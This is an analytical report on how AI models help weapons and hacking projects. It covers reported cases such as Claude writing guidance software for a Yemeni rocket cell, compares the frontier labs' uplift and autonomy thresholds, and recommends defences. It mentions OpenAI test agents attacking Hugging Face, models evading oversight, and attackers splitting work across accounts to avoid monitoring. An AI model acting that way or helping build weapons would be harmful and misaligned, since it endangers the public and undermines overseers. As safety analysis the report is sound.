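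The cases are not evidence of weapons programmes. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names partly to protect them. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* goes further than the findings, though the article mentions that the purpose of the research is uncertain. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

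Anthropic's tests showed that models such as Claude Opus 4, from 2025, fell well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but the company can no longer say the same of its current models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers had already released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

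### Weapons that are partly software

Advice and physical work are harder to tell apart with conventional weapons, because software is now part of the weapon. When Claude writes the program that steers a rocket, it produces one of the rocket's components. Anthropic describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| Case | What Claude did | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
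| Yemen, guided rocket and missiles | Wrote guidance and control software | A field test, which apparently failed |
| China, defence against torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages, and wrote parts of the control software | Documents and software |
| Russia, drone swarm | Wrote and tested software for coordination and targeting | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
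| China, suppression of air defences | Built about 16 software modules for planning attacks | Twelve versions of the software |
| Russia, procurement | Found suppliers and drafted paperwork | Orders for goods with both military and civilian uses |
| China, intelligence on microwave weapons | Gathered public information and wrote briefings | Reports for senior officials |

The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude had fairly high autonomy within this part of the programme, but people still had to build the rocket, fire it and bring back the results. Advice could also help with the physical work indirectly. After the failed test, a correct diagnosis from Claude could have spared the cell another launch, but Anthropic does not report whether the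 cell got one.

Acquisition also involves paperwork, and Claude reduced it for the Russian buyer, whose tenders covered around 40 items each. The buyer's requests, such as price comparisons and messages to suppliers in three languages, each looked like ordinary commerce. Claude could not make a supplier sell or get a shipment through customs.

In the drone case, the makers wanted a weapon that could choose targets and attack without a person's approval, but Claude worked under the direction of a small team of freelancers. Rating the case as high autonomy because of the drones' intended abilities would confuse the product with how people made it.

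Anthropic found no evidence that the Yemeni cell had put a working weapon into service, and the other cases stop at software, documents or orders. None of the cases has a comparison group. In the weapons design cases, the people already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so they might have finished the same software more slowly on their own or hired someone to write it. Banning them does not undo the help they received. The Yemeni cell, for example, had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

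### Novices or skilled people?

Most of the trials test novices, out of fear that AI will greatly increase the number of people who could build a weapon. The real cases suggest that partial help to skilled people may matter more. A specialist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a paper part and a physical part, and that AI helps only with the first.

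| Person | Paper part, without and with AI | Physical part | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5%, then 20% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| Trained scientist | 50%, then 90% | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The novice's uplift is 4 and the scientist's is only 1.8, but AI adds 15 successes per 100,000 attempts by novices and 8,000 per 100,000 attempts by scientists. The extra harm from the two groups would be equal only if about 530 novices tried for every scientist who did. If AI also made the novices 1.4 times as likely to manage the physical part, which is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task, the number would still be about 340.

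Novices vastly outnumber specialists, who have careers to lose and colleagues who may notice what they are doing. The answer therefore depends on how many people in each group would ever try, and there are too few past cases to estimate that. Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread biological agents as an aerosol or to use anthrax: Aum's failed programme and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before any trial. These two cases do not suggest that novices are the only concern.

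The few trials with experts suggest that AI helps them with written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from AI than students did, though the difference could be due to chance. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it on written tasks about dangerous scenarios. Even the best plans were not fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Like the mid-level hackers in CSIS's argument, they have general skills but lack particular ones. A novice who worked with AI for years might also reach their level, but an eight-week trial cannot measure that.

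Automation could eventually make the physical part easier for everyone. The same review reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on tests of laboratory automation, and it lists operating automated laboratories as a concern. Those tests covered instructions for machines, and someone would still need access to a suitable laboratory and materials. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right about new tools, that person would also need the expertise to notice when the machines went wrong.

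Help for skilled people is harder to block and to measure. Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so it did little to hinder the toxin research. A stricter filter would also stop researchers developing painkillers, because their requests look the same. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

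No published trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. The METR post argues that researchers should start designing such trials now, even though they will be much harder to run than trials with beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is easier to check whether a beginner has completed an established procedure than whether a specialist has made progress on something new. A trial that came close to real weapons research would also need stricter oversight than one in which students grow cells.

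## How safety thresholds use uplift and autonomy

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds in advance because they cannot wait for trials to settle how much a model helps experts. A threshold can depend on how much a model helps a person, whether it removes a particular bottleneck, or whether it can do the whole job. A model may meet one of these criteria well before the others, so a threshold's wording affects both when precautions begin and what assessors test.

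METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic word their thresholds for the same danger quite differently.

### The wording compared

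OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical means it creates a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds by the extra harm expected from a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

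| Policy and subject | Level | What the model can do | What the threshold turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking | High | Removes bottlenecks to running attacks on a larger scale, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and use of software flaws | Removing a bottleneck, with automation as the example |
| OpenAI, hacking | Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Automation, end to end in the second case |
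| OpenAI, biological and chemical | High | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Help to a person |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical | Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person when connected to equipment | Help to a person, or end-to-end automation |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to a person, measured by harm |
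| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to a person, measured by harm |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce and use known kinds of weapon | Help to a person |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-2 | Substitutes for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a new weapon | Removing a bottleneck |
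| Anthropic, hacking | None | – | – |

Anthropic, whose threat reports supply much of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking, has no threshold for hacking ability in its safety policy. Anterola and colleagues trace how this happened. In 2025, the policy listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but no result obliges it to add safeguards under the policy.

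CB-2 is the clearest use of the bottleneck view in any of the three policies. A model meets this threshold if a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) adopted this wording in May to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could make the threshold harder to reach. A model that halved such a team's working time might have counted as significant help before, but now it would also have to replace a leading specialist.

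Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on teamwork and management suggests a different objection. If she is right, a team might gain the equivalent of a leading specialist and still fail, or succeed without one because AI improved its ordinary work.

European rules lean towards uplift, judging by how OpenAI applies them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company's practices align with California's AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It describes the risk of cyber offence as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers to entry or increasing the impact. Neither example requires automation, so the definition clearly covers a model that only helps people. However, the definition establishes which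 risks OpenAI has to assess, not the level at which safeguards start.

### DeepMind's two cyber levels become one

Google DeepMind first set separate thresholds for autonomy and uplift in hacking, called "cyber autonomy" and "cyber enablement" (Google DeepMind, 2024). It reworded both around cost in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept only one in the September 2025 version.

| Version | Autonomy level | Uplift level |
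|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks |
| February 2025 | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |
| September 2025 and April 2026 | None | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

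The first rewording fixed a problem with the 2024 text. Under that text, a model that left 1% of the work to a person would not have reached the autonomy level, even though the hypothetical gang could have used it to make 100 times as many attempts. The rewording made cost the test, so full automation became only one way to meet it.

The second change may have left a gap. The old autonomy level covered opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, while the remaining level covers high-impact attacks. Thousands of small robberies could together do severe harm without any one of them being high-impact, and it is unclear from the current text whether Google DeepMind would count them. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures, which may be why it no longer has a level for opportunistic crime.

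The April 2026 version of the policy still covers autonomy, with a separate level for models that might be able to evade basic oversight and undermine human control. OpenAI made a similar division in 2025, when it split its old category of "model autonomy" into three. One of these, AI that speeds up AI research, became a full category with thresholds. OpenAI left the other two for further study. One of those two is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions that no person directs. Anthropic's policy likewise discusses autonomy mostly in connection with automated research and sabotage by AI systems.

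The companies therefore tend to use uplift to judge what criminals could do with a model and autonomy to judge what the model might do by itself. OpenAI's hacking thresholds are the main exception, since they apply an automation test to misuse.

### Which baseline, and how much harm

A threshold based on uplift also needs a baseline. For novices and known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

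These fixed baselines prevent a developer from reaching a dangerous level of capability through small increases without ever crossing the threshold. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 1.2 times as successful as the previous one, and the threshold is a doubling. The fourth model crosses it when measured against a fixed baseline (1.2⁴ = 2.07). If the developer compared each model only with the one before, none would ever cross it.

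However, a moving baseline can return when a company decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind may take into account that another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to release the model, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

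The amount of harm that counts as severe also varies. OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For comparison, Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that all cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's law sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. WannaCry, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, would be far below OpenAI's threshold but could be above California's, depending on which losses count.

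### When precautions begin

OpenAI requires a model that reaches High to have safeguards against misuse before outside users get it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, which can be months earlier, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

OpenAI's first framework also had Low and Medium levels, which the second dropped. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the second framework, accepts that these levels had little practical effect but argues that they helped people think about how capable each model was. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "tracked" levels below its main ones in April 2026, including one for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, but none for hacking.

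OpenAI's decisions on hacking show how quickly models can move from one level to the next. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into systems set up for the purpose, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution.

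Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It formally classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Astra's success on AISI's hardened range in December is consistent with that decision.

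In both cases OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had reached the threshold. This is sensible when a threshold is hard to test. A company cannot tell from a score of 76% on an exercise whether its model removes a bottleneck for real attackers, and if it waits until it is certain, it might find out only after someone has used the model to commit a crime.

Anthropic has been similarly cautious about CB-1 but not about CB-2. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Claude Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. No trial of experts in a physical laboratory has been published, so a judgement about CB-2 has to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot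 yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide such questions.

Misuse thresholds can also trigger precautions too late when the danger arises inside the company. Google DeepMind requires misuse measures only for models it releases to outside users, on the grounds that background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by staff. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no outsider was using them. In a similar case, Google DeepMind would have to rely on its separate oversight-evasion level, which covers high-risk internal use.

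OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as two separate reasons for stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What each kind of test can miss

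An assessor who asks only whether a model can complete an attack alone may overlook a model that supplies what a skilled person lacks. In the example below, system A is from the earlier four-step attack, with a 90% chance of success at two steps and 10% at the others. System B has an 80% chance at every step. The mid-level operator is good at the two steps where A is bad, and the expert has a 90% chance at each step.

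| System | Success without a person | Uplift for the mid-level operator | Uplift for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 81 | 1 |
| B | 41% | 64 | 1 |

If the threshold were a 10% success rate without human help, the developer would add safeguards to B and release A without them, even though A gives the mid-level operator more uplift. If the assessor instead measured uplift in experts, they would see no danger in either system, because neither improves an expert's odds. But an expert could leave B to run attacks day and night.

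*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes the first of these objections to the High threshold for hacking. It argues that AI might enormously help human attackers before it automates their work, and that a threshold requiring automation would miss this. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because OpenAI lists automation as a way to remove bottlenecks and doesn't say it is the only way. In practice, though, assessors are likely to test for the examples OpenAI gives.

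The critique also describes misuse of hacking and biology models as a relatively low-stakes problem, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because small cases of misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This reasoning is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the first serious misuse could be a disaster. It also depends on the developer noticing the misuse, which is harder when attackers use other people's access keys.

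Uplift tests also have limitations. They require an attacker with a baseline, which the Hugging Face attack lacked. They can also count help that doesn't change the outcome, as would have happened in Amazon's trial if the test had measured only the quality of the model's instruction.

Google DeepMind avoids this last error by requiring extra expected harm, but expected harm is harder to measure than ability. Someone has to estimate how many people will attack, which is the quantity on which experts disagree most. The answer also depends on who gets the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm expected from a public release by an exposure factor:

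harm under a given kind of release = exposure factor × harm under public release

The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher if anyone can download and modify the model. Suppose public access would add $4 billion of harm a year, and restricting access to vetted users would cut that to a tenth, or $400 million. If the threshold were $1 billion, the model would exceed it only with public access. A threshold based on ability doesn't depend on who has access, so outsiders can check it more easily. Because of this difference, a model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even though the two describe roughly the same danger.

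A bottleneck test fails when the assessors choose the wrong bottleneck or when many small gains add up. Small gains tripled the invented gang's successes, but its three weakest steps still failed 40% of the time, so an assessor looking for a bottleneck that had vanished would find none. The bottleneck can also change, as seems to have happened with evasion between the 2025 and 2026 tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and identify the stages where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage. Companies would need to revise that list with every major model.

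These errors mostly affect different models, so a developer could reduce them by requiring safeguards after any one of the three results. This would cause more false alarms and more restrictions on legitimate users. OpenAI already does something similar in biology, where either helping an expert or full automation is enough to meet the Critical threshold.

### What follows for defence

Defenders can use the same analysis to decide where to focus. Breaking one link stops an attempt, and defenders can notice the attacker at each link. CSIS applies this even to single exploits, since many that Mythos Preview produced combined several flaws. CSIS recommends dividing a network into sections and giving each account only the access it needs, so that an intruder who gets past one control is contained.

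Detection is especially useful against AI because it makes retrying risky. Suppose an intrusion takes six steps and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each attempt at a step. An intruder who succeeds at every step the first time escapes notice 26% of the time (0.8⁶), while one who needs two tries at each step escapes notice only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). A company that responds to the first alarm therefore removes one of the main advantages models had on the cyber ranges, where they could retry without being stopped.

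Defenders also get more lasting value from protecting steps that AI has not made easier. In hacking, these include obtaining a valid password and turning stolen data into money. According to figures cited by CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and weak identity controls mattered in almost 90% of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. Stronger login checks would therefore help against many attacks, whether or not AI was involved. The equivalent for biological weapons is control over materials, equipment and laboratory access, which better advice does not supply.

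AI companies can also assess an account's requests together, which could expose a group like GTG-1002 that splits its attack into innocent-looking tasks. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the account is malicious from 0.1% to only 0.2%. Ten independent ones raise it to about 51%, because each doubles the odds. The company could then investigate, although nearly half of the accounts it flagged at that point would be innocent.

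Real requests are not independent, and security researchers ask for many of the same things as criminals. Reviewing whole accounts also takes a lot of computing. In 2024, Anthropic outlined a plan for this in which a small, efficient model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. An attacker can still spread the work across several accounts or companies so that no single developer sees enough of it.

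### When attackers go around the obstacle

The main objection to breaking one link is that attackers will find another way. Extortionists who take cryptocurrency don't need the money mules who once limited bank fraud, and the reseller whom Anthropic banned for biological requests sent them to another company's model. Anterola and colleagues include alternatives of this kind in their model of how attackers get in:

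chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance through a software flaw)

If phishing and exploiting software flaws each work 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 51% of the time. A company that blocked phishing completely would reduce this to 30%, preventing about two in five break-ins. If the attacker then put the spare effort into software flaws and raised that success rate to 40%, the company would have prevented only about one in five. AI probably makes such switching easier, since a model can suggest another approach and write new tools for it.

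The objection is weaker when the alternatives are expensive or few, as they were for spammers who needed a new bank. Switching routes may also expose the attacker to a control that the original route avoided, which is one reason to have several controls. The best place to intervene is therefore a step that every practical route shares. For a gang, that step may be getting paid. A saboteur doesn't need to be paid, so a company facing both has to stop the saboteur inside its own network.
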